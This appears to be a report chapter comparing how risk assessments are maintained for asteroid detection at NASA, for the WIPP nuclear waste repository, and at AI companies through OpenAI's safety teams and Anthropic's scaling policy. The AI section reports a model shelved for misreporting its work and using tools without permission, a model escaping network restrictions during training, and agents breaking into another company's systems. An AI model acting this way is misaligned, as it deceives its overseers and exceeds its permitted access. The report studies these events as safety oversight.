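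The asteroid was also moving away and fading. By the end of January only larger telescopes could measure it usefully, and moonlight prevented any observations from 9 to 15 February, when the impact probability was high and the public was watching. Observers then turned to some of the world's largest telescopes. They shared their schedules through the network, which saved scarce telescope time while still leaving more than one observatory to check each result.

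The ATLAS team also found a faint trace of the asteroid in an image from two days before its discovery. Archived images had ended an earlier and potentially worse alarm in 2004, when the estimated chance that Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres wide, would hit Earth 25 years later reached almost 3%. Within days, astronomers found Apophis in images that another survey had taken three months before anyone knew it existed, and these ruled out the impact.

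A small chance remained that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon. In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope detected the asteroid again, when it was fainter than any near-Earth object astronomers had detected before. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) predicts that the asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre. Ground-based telescopes could not have settled the question for another two years.

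### One full-time official

In its 2014 audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General found that one executive at headquarters ran the whole programme, with no staff of his own. In the 2013 financial year he oversaw $20.5 million spread over 64 grants, contracts and orders. He recommended who should get the money and monitored how they spent it. By his own account, his superiors had never departed from his advice. The Inspector General found no fraud but plenty of opportunity for it, and also found that the programme had awarded $6.5 million to a survey whose ability to find asteroids had declined steeply. The programme had no plan setting out milestones and costs, so managers could not say what resources they needed or when they would meet the legal target.

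NASA used the audit to justify creating the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. The new office signed agreements with other agencies, and NASA continued the exercises in which officials rehearse for an impact. But in May 2025 the auditors found that the office had only one full-time civil servant, a contractor and some part-time staff, equivalent to about three full-time jobs in all. They judged that the situation was largely the same as in 2014. In December 2024 the planetary defense officer and the manager of the observing programme were both serving in an acting capacity. By early 2026 Fast was speaking as planetary defense officer.

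NASA had already identified the problem twice. Its policy office drafted an assessment in July 2023 but never released it, because the office expected resistance from senior managers. In March 2025 NASA announced that it was closing the policy office. The planetary defence staff wrote their own plan in September 2023 and discussed it with their superiors six months later, but nothing had come of it by January 2025. The NASA Office of Inspector General recommended that NASA use both documents. Without the auditors, the policy office's assessment might well have been lost when the office closed.

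The observatories have a similar weakness. Managers of the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona, one of the most productive, told the auditors that many of their small staff may retire soon and that their grants do not cover on-the-job training for successors.

### Money

The search cost about $4 million a year from 2002 to 2009. Its budget rose to about $20 million in 2011 and $40 million in 2014, but was only $41 million in 2025, a cut after inflation. Annual discoveries of objects over 140 metres fell from nearly 500 in 2014 to about 400 in 2024. At 400 a year, NASA would need almost 29 more years to find 90% of them.

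NASA is developing NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect the heat of asteroids, including dark ones and those closer to the Sun than ground telescopes can search. NASA withheld the money the project requested for 2021, and in 2023 gave it $90 million of the $174 million the project had expected to need. The estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and the launch deadline moved from 2026 to June 2028. Renegotiating two contracts after the delays added $136 million to the cost, more than the $84 million shortfall in 2023.

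In 2025 the White House proposed cutting NASA's 2026 budget by 24% and its science budget, which pays for the asteroid search, by 47%. It also wanted to cancel a spacecraft's visit to Apophis, which will pass within about 32,000 kilometres of the Earth in April 2029. Members of Congress from both parties supported planetary defence at a hearing that May, though the Democrats were more worried about the cuts. Work on NEO Surveyor continued. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* gives a planned launch date of September 2027, and NASA (2026) reported in October that the telescope's sunshade was ready. If the telescope needs the expected 10 to 12 years, it will be the late 2030s before NASA reaches its 2020 target. No later mission has funding, and the auditors expect spending on planetary defence to fall sharply once the telescope is in space.

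### Why the programme lasted

The search budget stayed at $4 million for four years after Congress passed the 2005 law, and NASA faced no penalty for missing the deadline. The law's main effect was to give outsiders a basis for criticizing the agency. In 2010 the National Research Council reported that NASA would miss the target for lack of resources. In 2020 the inspector general recommended that NASA ask for enough money to meet it, and the agency then committed to NEO Surveyor. A 2022 law requires an annual report until NASA reaches the 90% target.

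All of these depended on the target being a number. The 2025 audit cites the 140-metre goal as a model because it has a measure, a target and a date. It contrasts this with NASA's aim to increase its contributions to international cooperation, which nobody could be shown to have missed. Senator Grassley and the defenders of the Office of Net Assessment could argue about whether that office was doing its job partly because it had no numerical target. Having a number to count towards has probably helped the asteroid programme more than the legal duty alone would have.

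The explosion over Chelyabinsk, Russia, deserves less credit for the growth of the asteroid search budget than it usually gets. An 18-metre object exploded over the city in February 2013 and injured more than 1,000 people, and the budget doubled the next year. But the budget had already grown fivefold before the explosion, and NASA had another reason to look for asteroids at the time, because it was planning to capture a small one for astronauts to visit.

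The asteroid search has benefited from other scientific work but also competes with it for money. Telescopes built for other purposes ended the alarm over 2024 YR4, much as climate models built to study global warming were later used to study nuclear winter. NASA also revived a retired infrared telescope, which found 215 near-Earth objects before the agency shut it down in August 2024. But the search is funded through a science division that also pays for missions to Mars and prefers exploration. The auditors concluded that the search had lost out for most of a decade because many scientists think less of applied work.

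A numerical target also directs attention to whatever it counts. Neither 2024 YR4 nor the Chelyabinsk object was large enough to count towards the 140-metre goal. In July 2019 astronomers discovered an asteroid between 60 and 130 metres wide on the day it passed well inside the Moon's orbit.

### An unusually easy hazard

A sceptic could say that this proves little about other risks. Asteroids follow known laws of motion and do not change course in response to an assessment, as a rival army might. A well-measured orbit stays useful for decades, so each discovery adds to the earlier ones, whereas a study of nuclear war goes out of date when arsenals change.

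The objection is right about the calculation. Automatic reassessment works because everyone agrees on the physics and new data arrive in a form that a computer can use, and few of the other hazards in this report meet both conditions. But nothing about asteroids made it easy to fund the search or staff the office. The programme had a popular cause, a clear number and a law behind it, yet it could still depend on one full-time official, so importance alone is probably not enough to protect work on a harder subject.

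At the discovery rate of the early 1990s, a census of dangerous asteroids would have taken centuries. Congress could ask for 90% of asteroids of a given size to be found only after the 1992 workshop had chosen the size and worked out which telescopes could find them.

Parts of the assessment still go out of date, because the harm an impact would do depends on which people and equipment are exposed to it. When the search began, astronomers would have treated a 60-metre asteroid hitting the Moon as a spectacle. By 2025, they had to consider what the debris might do to satellites and to astronauts on or near the Moon.

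## A nuclear waste repository that must be reassessed every five years

NASA faces no penalty for missing its legal target for finding asteroids. Congress was stricter with the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository for radioactive waste in a salt bed 655 metres below New Mexico. The US Department of Energy, which runs the plant, has to keep showing that the waste will stay underground for 10,000 years after the site closes. The department may continue burying waste there only while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accepts its case.

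The waste comes from making nuclear weapons. Most of it is clothing, tools, rags, soil and sludge contaminated with plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. Salt flows very slowly under pressure, so it should eventually close around the drums and seal them in. The law sets the 10,000-year period, but the waste will still be dangerous when it ends. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so about three-quarters of it will remain.

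### The certificate and how to lose it

EPA (1998) certified the plant in May of that year, allowing burial to begin, and attached four conditions. One required EPA to approve how each site checks its waste before sending it. The first waste arrived in March 1999. By law the department must then apply for recertification every five years until the plant closes, so the assessment is a condition of operating. The next section covers similar conditions that some AI companies have set themselves in their safety frameworks.

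EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification* describes the procedure. EPA first checks that the application is complete, which can take years of questions and answers. It then has six months to reach a decision.

| Application | EPA's decision |
|---|---|
| October 1996 | Certified, May 1998 |
| 2004 | Recertified, March 2006 |
| March 2009 | Recertified, November 2010 |
| March 2014 | Recertified, July 2017 |
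| March 2019 | Recertified, May 2022 |

The plant could not have opened without the first certificate. EPA can suspend the certificate at its discretion, or revoke it through formal rulemaking. After a revocation, eCFR's *Conditions of compliance certification* requires the department to retrieve the buried waste "as soon as practicable and to the extent practicable". Retrieval becomes harder every year. By March 2026 the plant had taken about 80,600 cubic metres of waste, or 46% of its legal capacity, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Supplement Analysis for the Proposed Action to Excavate and Use Additional Disposal Panels* (2026). Suspension is a more believable threat, because more than a dozen government sites have nowhere else to bury this waste, but EPA would hesitate to use it for the same reason.

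The five-year cycle has also lengthened. In August 2023 EPA agreed to count the five years from the date on which it had judged the previous application complete. It had judged the 2019 application complete in November 2021, so the next fell due on 26 November 2026, seven years and eight months after the last. EPA argued that the extra time would allow more experiments and more discussion between the two agencies, and the 2019 application had needed more work. But a slow review now delays the next application. The department expects to bury waste until 2083. If every completeness check takes as long as the last, it will submit about seven more applications between 2026 and then, compared with eleven on the original schedule.

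### From 1,200 possibilities to one curve

The assessment starts with a list of everything that might affect the repository. Specialists divide the entries into features (such as a pocket of brine under the salt), events (a drill hitting the waste) and processes (steel drums rusting and giving off gas). The department began with about 1,200 entries and reduced them to 237. EPA (1998), a review of the list, explains that the department gave each one a number and a letter for its origin: N for nature, W for the waste and the repository, and H for human activity.

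The analysts then decide which entries to model. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Appendix SCR-2014 Feature, Event, and Process Screening for PA* (2014) lists three grounds for leaving one out: the regulations exclude it, it is too improbable, or its consequences are too small. According to the federal standards reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website of regulations, an assessment may leave out anything with less than 1 chance in 10,000 of happening in 10,000 years, or about 1 in 100 million a year.

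The rules set some assumptions about people, since nobody can forecast what they will do in the year 9000. According to CustomsMobile's *Scope of performance assessments*, analysts must assume that mining has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in each century. Over 100 centuries, the chance of mining at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. For deep drilling, analysts assume that the average rate in the surrounding oil and gas region over the past hundred years will continue.

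Drilling matters most, because the model predicts no release if people don't disturb the salt. A drill could bring waste up directly, or gas pressure could blow loose solids up the hole. Contaminated brine could also rise to the surface, or leak into a layer of rock above the repository and travel sideways.

The computer model separates what scientists do not know about the site from what may happen there by chance. Analysts first pick a value for each uncertain quantity, such as how easily plutonium dissolves in brine. They then use those values to simulate 10,000 possible futures, with boreholes drilled at different times and places. They do this for 100 sets of values, then repeat the whole exercise twice with new sets to check that the result does not depend on which values they happened to pick, for a total of 3 million futures. Running the full physics for each future would take too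 long, so they model representative cases and interpolate between them.

The result is a curve that gives the chance of exceeding each size of release. EPA measures releases in units scaled to the amount of radioactivity the repository will hold at closure, so a fuller repository may release more. The limits apply at two points:

- the chance of releasing more than 1 unit in 10,000 years must be no higher than 1 in 10;
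- the chance of releasing more than 10 units must be no higher than 1 in 1,000.

The curve in the department's 2019 application shows a 1 in 10 chance that more than 0.06853 units will escape over 10,000 years. The limit at that probability is 1 unit, so the repository passes by a factor of about 15. The curve also shows a 1 in 1,000 chance that more than 0.7505 units will escape, which is about a thirteenth of the limit at that probability.

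EPA did not simply accept these figures. EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2022), the latest decision, reports what happened when the agency changed the inputs it doubted and ran the model again:

| Version of the model | Release at 1 in 10 | Release at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Department's application | 0.069 | 0.751 |
| Earlier method for sealed boreholes | 0.079 | 0.895 |
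| Corrected chemistry of dissolved plutonium and similar elements | 0.078 | 1.186 |
| All of EPA's changes | 0.167 | 1.766 |
| Legal limit | 1 | 10 |

With EPA's changes, the calculated release more than doubled but stayed below a fifth of either limit. The rerun also kept one deliberate overestimate, the assumption that certain empty tunnels would stay open for 10,000 years, although the salt will close them.

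This is a much more demanding check than Brookhaven's collider or the Fukushima plant received. It is not fully independent, though, because EPA used the department's own computer codes. If those codes leave out some way for waste to escape, both agencies' estimates of how much escapes will be too low. The groups that calculate asteroid impacts, by contrast, run separate systems.

### The list as a record of assumptions

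WIPP's screening list makes it harder to unknowingly break an assumption, as the manager of the imaginary dam did by raising the water level. Every entry has a number, a decision and a written argument, including those that analysts left out of the analysis. Each new application must also identify "any activities or assumptions that deviate" from the previous application, according to the rule as published by the compliance firm J. J. Keller.

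Before the first recertification, Wagner, Kirkes and Martell (2003) tested the list's original arguments against what scientists had learned since. EPA (2006) checked the results. Of the 237 entries, 106 had not changed, 118 needed only new wording or extra evidence, and 13 had changed in some further way. The team could concentrate on those 13 because their predecessors had written down their reasons for the others.

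The department later had to reconsider brine radiolysis, in which radiation splits the water in brine and produces gas. Gas raises the pressure underground, which drives most of the ways waste could escape. Through the 2014 application, the department left this source of gas out of the model because the waste contained too little plutonium for it to matter. Then the government added six tonnes of surplus plutonium to the waste bound for WIPP. Scientists had also lowered their estimate of the gas that microbes would produce, which made other sources more important. The department included radiolysis in the 2019 model.

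A decision about surplus plutonium had removed the reason for the exclusion, though the physics had not changed. The department noticed because it updates its waste inventory every year and has to use it in the assessment. Brookhaven had no such routine when it upgraded its collider.

Old records can also expose a bad new assumption. In the model, if somebody drills through the waste and later fills the whole hole with cement, nothing escapes through it. The department raised its estimate of the chance of such a seal from 4% in 2014 to 40% in 2019, which considerably lowered the calculated releases. The estimate rose because the department had stopped counting boreholes across the whole New Mexico part of the region and counted only those in an area with potash, a mineral used in fertiliser, where the rules require complete seals.

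EPA pointed out that drillers can get a waiver where the ground holds no potash worth mining. The department had found in its 1996 application that WIPP was on such ground. Even in the potash area, about 60% of the boreholes plugged since 1988 had no complete seal. EPA rejected the new method and told the department to return to the old one unless it could justify another.

The system responds more slowly when an assumption is doubtful and nobody has agreed on a replacement. Since the first application, the model has assumed an even split between two chemical forms of plutonium. One of them dissolves more easily, and evidence has been growing that it will dominate underground. EPA raised the problem when it reviewed the 2014 application, but the 2019 model still used the even split. In 2022 EPA told the department to assume the more soluble form in future unless it had better evidence. It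 also warned against using the 2019 model uncorrected as the baseline for the next application. Doing so would have passed the disputed assumptions on to the next team.

### Two accidents in February 2014

On 5 February 2014, a truck carrying salt caught fire underground. Six of the 86 people in the mine went to hospital after breathing smoke. Nine days later, a drum from Los Alamos National Laboratory overheated and burst. It released plutonium and americium into the tunnels, and a small amount reached the surface. About twenty workers had traces of contamination, at levels that posed little danger to their health. The plant buried no waste for almost three years.

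The Department of Energy's investigators concluded that both accidents were preventable. The truck was nearly thirty years old and coated with flammable residue, and its automatic fire-suppression system was out of use. Crews maintained the waste-handling vehicles much better than the ones that only hauled salt, though a fire on either could fill the mine with smoke.

The drum contained nitrate salts, which help other materials burn. Specialists at Los Alamos had advised mixing such salts with a mineral absorbent, such as clay cat litter. The packing instructions lost the condition that made this advice safe, that the absorbent be mineral. They called for an organic one, and workers used a litter made from wheat, which can act as fuel. At WIPP, the ventilation switched to filters when a monitor detected radiation, but leaking dampers let some air bypass the filters. The investigators also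 found that staff had come to accept broken equipment as normal and were reluctant to report problems, and that the department's local office had not corrected this.

The certified assessment could not have prevented any of this, because the release limits cover the 10,000 years after disposal. Other rules governed the truck, the filters and the emergency drills. On 26 March 2014, less than six weeks after the drum burst, the department submitted its third recertification application on schedule. EPA approved it in 2017 and noted that the decision was unrelated to the resumption of burial, which had already begun. An organisation can therefore analyse the distant future carefully while neglecting basic safety equipment such as fire extinguishers, and a regulator who reads only the long-term assessment will not notice the neglect.

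The accidents did change the long-term assessment. Contamination kept crews from maintaining the tunnels at the south end, and the roof there became unsafe. The department abandoned one of its ten disposal areas and left several others without their planned seals, and the 2019 model had to include both changes. The department asked for two new areas to replace the lost space. EPA (2025) also had doubts about several inputs to that request, but approved it after its own analysis showed releases below the limits. The department now wants to dig seven more.

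The waste that has not yet reached WIPP is a more immediate danger. About 2,600 drums are still at Los Alamos, where wildfires came close in 2000 and 2011. KRWG's *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste...* (2026) reports that New Mexico moved on 4 December 2026 to revoke the plant's separate state permit for hazardous waste, to force the department to remove the drums. WSOC-TV's longer version of the story adds that the state wants them gone by the end of 2031 and that WIPP will keep operating while officials draft a new permit. An earlier deadline for moving the drums passed in 2014, the year of the accidents.

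### Warning people who are not yet born

Recertification stops when the plant closes. After that, the main risk is that somebody drills into the waste without knowing it is there. The 1998 certificate requires the department to plan markers and other lasting warnings, but the department does not have to submit the plan until its last application before closure. That application is due in the 2080s on the current schedule. Experts working for Sandia National Laboratories sketched designs for the site, including fields of giant spikes, more than ninety years before that date.

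Other countries with nuclear waste have the same problem, and the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ran a joint project on it from 2011 to 2018. Its 2019 final report sorts 35 methods into nine groups. The methods include archives, markers, time capsules, land-use rules, international agreements, museums and art. Two of the methods are sets of documents. A Key Information File would be a few dozen pages for readers with no technical training, with copies kept in many places. A Set of Essential Records would hold the technical detail a future engineer would need to reassess the site or dig up the waste.

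The agency recommends using many methods at once because each depends on something that may not last. An archive needs an institution to pay for it, and a land-use rule needs a government to enforce it. A stone marker can outlast both, but it works only if people can still read it and believe it. The agency therefore combines methods that rely on an unbroken chain of people with methods, such as markers, that could inform a finder directly after the chain has broken. The methods should also refer to one another, so that a marker leads to an archive and the short file leads to the long one.

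If five methods each have an even chance of surviving 500 years and fail independently, the chance of losing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But a war or the collapse of a state could close the archive, end the land-use rules and scatter the museum's collection at the same time, which would make the chance of losing all five much higher. A sixth method that depends on the same government would help very little.

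Nobody can test any of this over WIPP's 10,000 years. The project looked for evidence in history, including the stones that Japanese villages put up after tsunamis. In Aneyoshi, a stone tells people not to build below it. The villagers obeyed, and the 2011 wave stopped short of their homes. Elsewhere on the same coast, people had built below such stones. These examples show that a warning can last for decades and still go unheeded. But they cover at most a hundredth of the 10,000 years, and historians cannot study the warnings that vanished. A marker might also attract people, as royal tombs attracted robbers.

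An agency could run shorter tests, such as giving the short file to strangers to see whether they understand it, or asking new staff to repeat an old calculation using only the records. EPA's inspections already do something similar. In May 2024 its experts visited the Los Alamos team whose experiments were supposed to settle which form of plutonium will dominate at WIPP. According to EPA's *WIPP News*, the reports and data from the work with plutonium and iron metal fell short of the quality standards, so the department cannot use them in its assessment. A second team at the same office, which studied microbes, had kept good records, and EPA required only one improvement.

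## Risk assessment inside AI companies

A law lets EPA demand better evidence about the waste in New Mexico, but the companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly wrote their own rules for assessing catastrophic risk and can rewrite them. Their models change every few months, and competitors are eager to hire their staff. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has dissolved three safety teams since 2023, so its record is a good case for studying what remains of an assessment after the people who wrote it leave.

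### OpenAI's safety teams

| Team | Began | Led by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Dissolved, May 2024 |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | Aleksander Mądry, then Joaquin Quiñonero Candela; Dylan Scandinaro from February 2026 | Kept, with changes of leader and a gap |
| AGI Readiness | By 2024 | Miles Brundage | Dissolved, October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Joshua Achiam | Dissolved, February 2026 |

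The task of OpenAI's Superalignment team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. The team lasted ten months, until May 2024, when Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and Leike resigned and OpenAI moved the remaining staff into other research groups.

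The company told Bloomberg that it was integrating the work more deeply into its research. Leike wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests.

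Nobody outside OpenAI could check this, because the company had published neither a schedule nor a count of its chips. NASA also missed its asteroid target, but auditors could measure by how much. OpenAI's promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a share of the chips the company had in 2023. If the total doubled every year, that share would be 2.5% of the total by 2026.

The research survived better than the team did. The team had published its early results, including experiments on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Leike soon took up similar work at Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI staff had founded. John Schulman, who had taken over the alignment work at OpenAI, joined Anthropic in August 2024. That month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a critic of the company, told Fortune that departures during the year had cut the staff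 working on long-term safety from about 30 to 16. At the dam office's turnover of 20% a year, a team would take about three years to lose half its staff.

Staff who leave OpenAI for a competitor take their knowledge with them, but they can no longer examine OpenAI's unreleased models. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing staff had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the clause. Because of that clause, the silence of people who left before then is poor evidence that they were content.

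The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AI that matches people at most intellectual work. When Brundage left in October 2024, the company moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and spread the other members among existing teams. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready, and that he doubted OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He wanted more freedom to publish, and OpenAI said it supported his decision to work outside the company. OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team, a handful of people who were supposed to keep the company to its stated purpose, with less publicity. It described the change as routine reorganisation and made Achiam its "chief futurist".

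Preparedness, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, has lasted longest, even though its leaders changed. OpenAI moved Mądry from leading it to research on reasoning in July 2024. Quiñonero Candela left the post in 2025 and became head of recruiting, and Altman advertised the job at the end of that year. In between, a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group oversaw the assessments. The work probably survived because each major release needed it. Superalignment was preparing for systems that did not exist yet, so product teams did not need its work yet.

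### OpenAI's framework and the model it held back

Preparedness also had to maintain a safety framework, a document listing the capabilities that could make a model catastrophically dangerous, a threshold for each, and what the company must do when a model reaches one. For example, a framework might set a threshold at helping a novice make a dangerous virus. Testers would ask the model to explain the steps where novices usually fail. If it could, the company would have to block such answers and protect the model from theft before releasing it.

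OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models' ability to act on their own. It rated each risk from low to critical. OpenAI could release a model only if every rating was medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if none was critical.

The April 2025 revision kept cybersecurity and narrowed the weapons category to biology and chemistry. It dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through other policies, and turned part of the autonomy category into one on AI self-improvement. It also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor released a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards, provided OpenAI said so publicly. One way to reach the critical level for self-improvement was to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and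 sustain that pace for several months.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model would carry on without asking permission and use outside tools even when that could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within bounds. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

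This is good evidence that a company can lose most of its early safety leaders and still have people with the authority to hold back a product. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product. Delaying it therefore had a lower commercial cost than delaying a model that customers loved but that had a small chance of causing a disaster. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny because its agents had broken into another company's systems that summer.

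The reported reasons for pausing the release of GPT-6.1 Astra concerned the model's conduct, and none was that it had reached a capability threshold. OpenAI had rated the earlier GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity on 3 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

Shelving a release also does not reduce the risks of using a model inside the company. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to be offline, got through a gap in the network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitors raised an alarm after 15 minutes and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

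### One threshold, nine versions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023 and calls it the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had issued nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If models help build better models, which then help even more, all the other dangers could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

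The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes it possible to follow the threshold from one version to the next:

| Version | What happened to the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | No threshold for AI research; one for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added, for models that can significantly advance AI development |
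| 2.1, March 2025 | Split into two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Levels kept; security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Whole policy rewritten |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Doubling of progress defined more closely |
| 3.2 and 3.3, April and May 2026 | No change listed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Revised to exclude cases where AI only keeps progress steady |

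Anthropic has used the idea of doubled progress since 2024. It measured progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in method. In version 2.0, it estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Doubling that pace would fit two years' growth into one, an increase of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. The current version gives an example with a baseline of 9-fold a year, so doubled progress means 81-fold.

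The baseline has changed, however. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly growth factor, so if growth averaged 9-fold a year but reached 12-fold in its best period, the threshold would rise from 81-fold to 144-fold.

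The July revision addressed a case that had come up in discussion, in which research is getting harder and progress would slow by half without AI, but AI keeps it at the old pace. Anthropic decided that this should not count as crossing the threshold, since the two effects could go on cancelling out. That is a sensible reading of a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement, but it means a company could come to depend on AI for much of its research without crossing it. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

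In the rewrite, Anthropic removed the lower of the two thresholds, which was automating the work of an entry-level researcher. The remaining threshold is met either by doubled progress or by a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic now writes that adding earlier thresholds may be sensible, although it had one before the rewrite. A separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, including AI companies, covers part of the same danger.

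The largest change was to what happens once a model crosses a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include ambitious security projects, complete logs of its AI development and published risk reports. It promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead, or if all its serious competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Otherwise it makes no firm promise to stop, though it says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

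Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about such limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right to me, though the first raises an awkward question about the earlier promise, which was meant to bind the company precisely when stopping became expensive.

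In an earlier case, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out in May 2025 that the company had released such a model without keeping the promise in full. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one contained capability thresholds for the fourth level. The changelog now records the decision under March 2025 and explains that thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels.

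Few of the organisations in this report kept such a good record of why they changed their minds. A new employee can learn what Anthropic dropped, and the reason it gave, from four pages. The record's general descriptions of the changes are less reliable than its details. In the entry for version 3.1, Anthropic calls the changes "mostly clarificatory", but in the next sentence it says that the change to this threshold was partly substantive.

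The same few people have also stayed involved with the policy. AI Productivity reports that the job of Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees it, passed from Sam McCandlish to Jared Kaplan in October 2024. Both are co-founders of the company, and McCandlish was still leading much of its safety work two years later. Other safety staff have left, including Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, but the policy has not yet had to continue without its founders, as the Office of Net Assessment did in 2015.

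### Less than two, about two, met

Deciding whether Anthropic had reached the threshold took most of 2026. In a report that February, the company concluded that it had not. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the section on automated research, which drew partly on a survey of how much staff thought AI was helping them. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and people answer such questions unreliably. METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

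Even an accurate survey would be hard to convert into a rate of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the problem with a simple model in which researchers need both their own labour and computing power for experiments:

speed of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

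If computing power stays the same, doubling the speed at which methods improve takes four times as much research labour. Models also improve with more training compute, so Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress, which takes four to nine times as much labour. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so she puts the figure today at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. The agreement is suggestive, but the model's exponents are assumptions, and METR had criticised self-reports in the spring.

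In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though a factor above two seemed plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the main indicators.

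"Not yet by a factor of 2" is an accurate but misleading description of 1.97, because readers of the public report could not tell that Anthropic was within 2% of the threshold on one of its own measures. The conclusion lost its uncertainty between two versions of the same document, without any change of staff. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

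METR published its own measurement on the same day, 5 November. It found that Anthropic's models had improved on a combined index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate for well-specified tasks was around two, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

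A threshold of two lies in the middle of that range, so the data alone could not show whether Anthropic had met it. The policy's wording could settle the question, because the threshold requires only that Anthropic "observe or expect" the doubling. That week the prospectus for the company's share sale warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra argued that it already had. On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not cite observations of current models, and so did not concede METR's point about July.

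The company had a strong reason to be careful about this sentence, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. Its voluntary policy carries no comparable penalty. The same acceleration would fall well short of OpenAI's critical level, which requires progress to be five times as fast, so the two companies have very different thresholds for the runaway research they both claim to watch for.

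### Outsiders with access

METR's three reviews of Anthropic that autumn, and the placements that followed, gave the companies different degrees of control:

| Arrangement | What the assessors could see | What the company could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of misalignment risk, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact it |
| METR's two reports on research speed, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact any non-public information |
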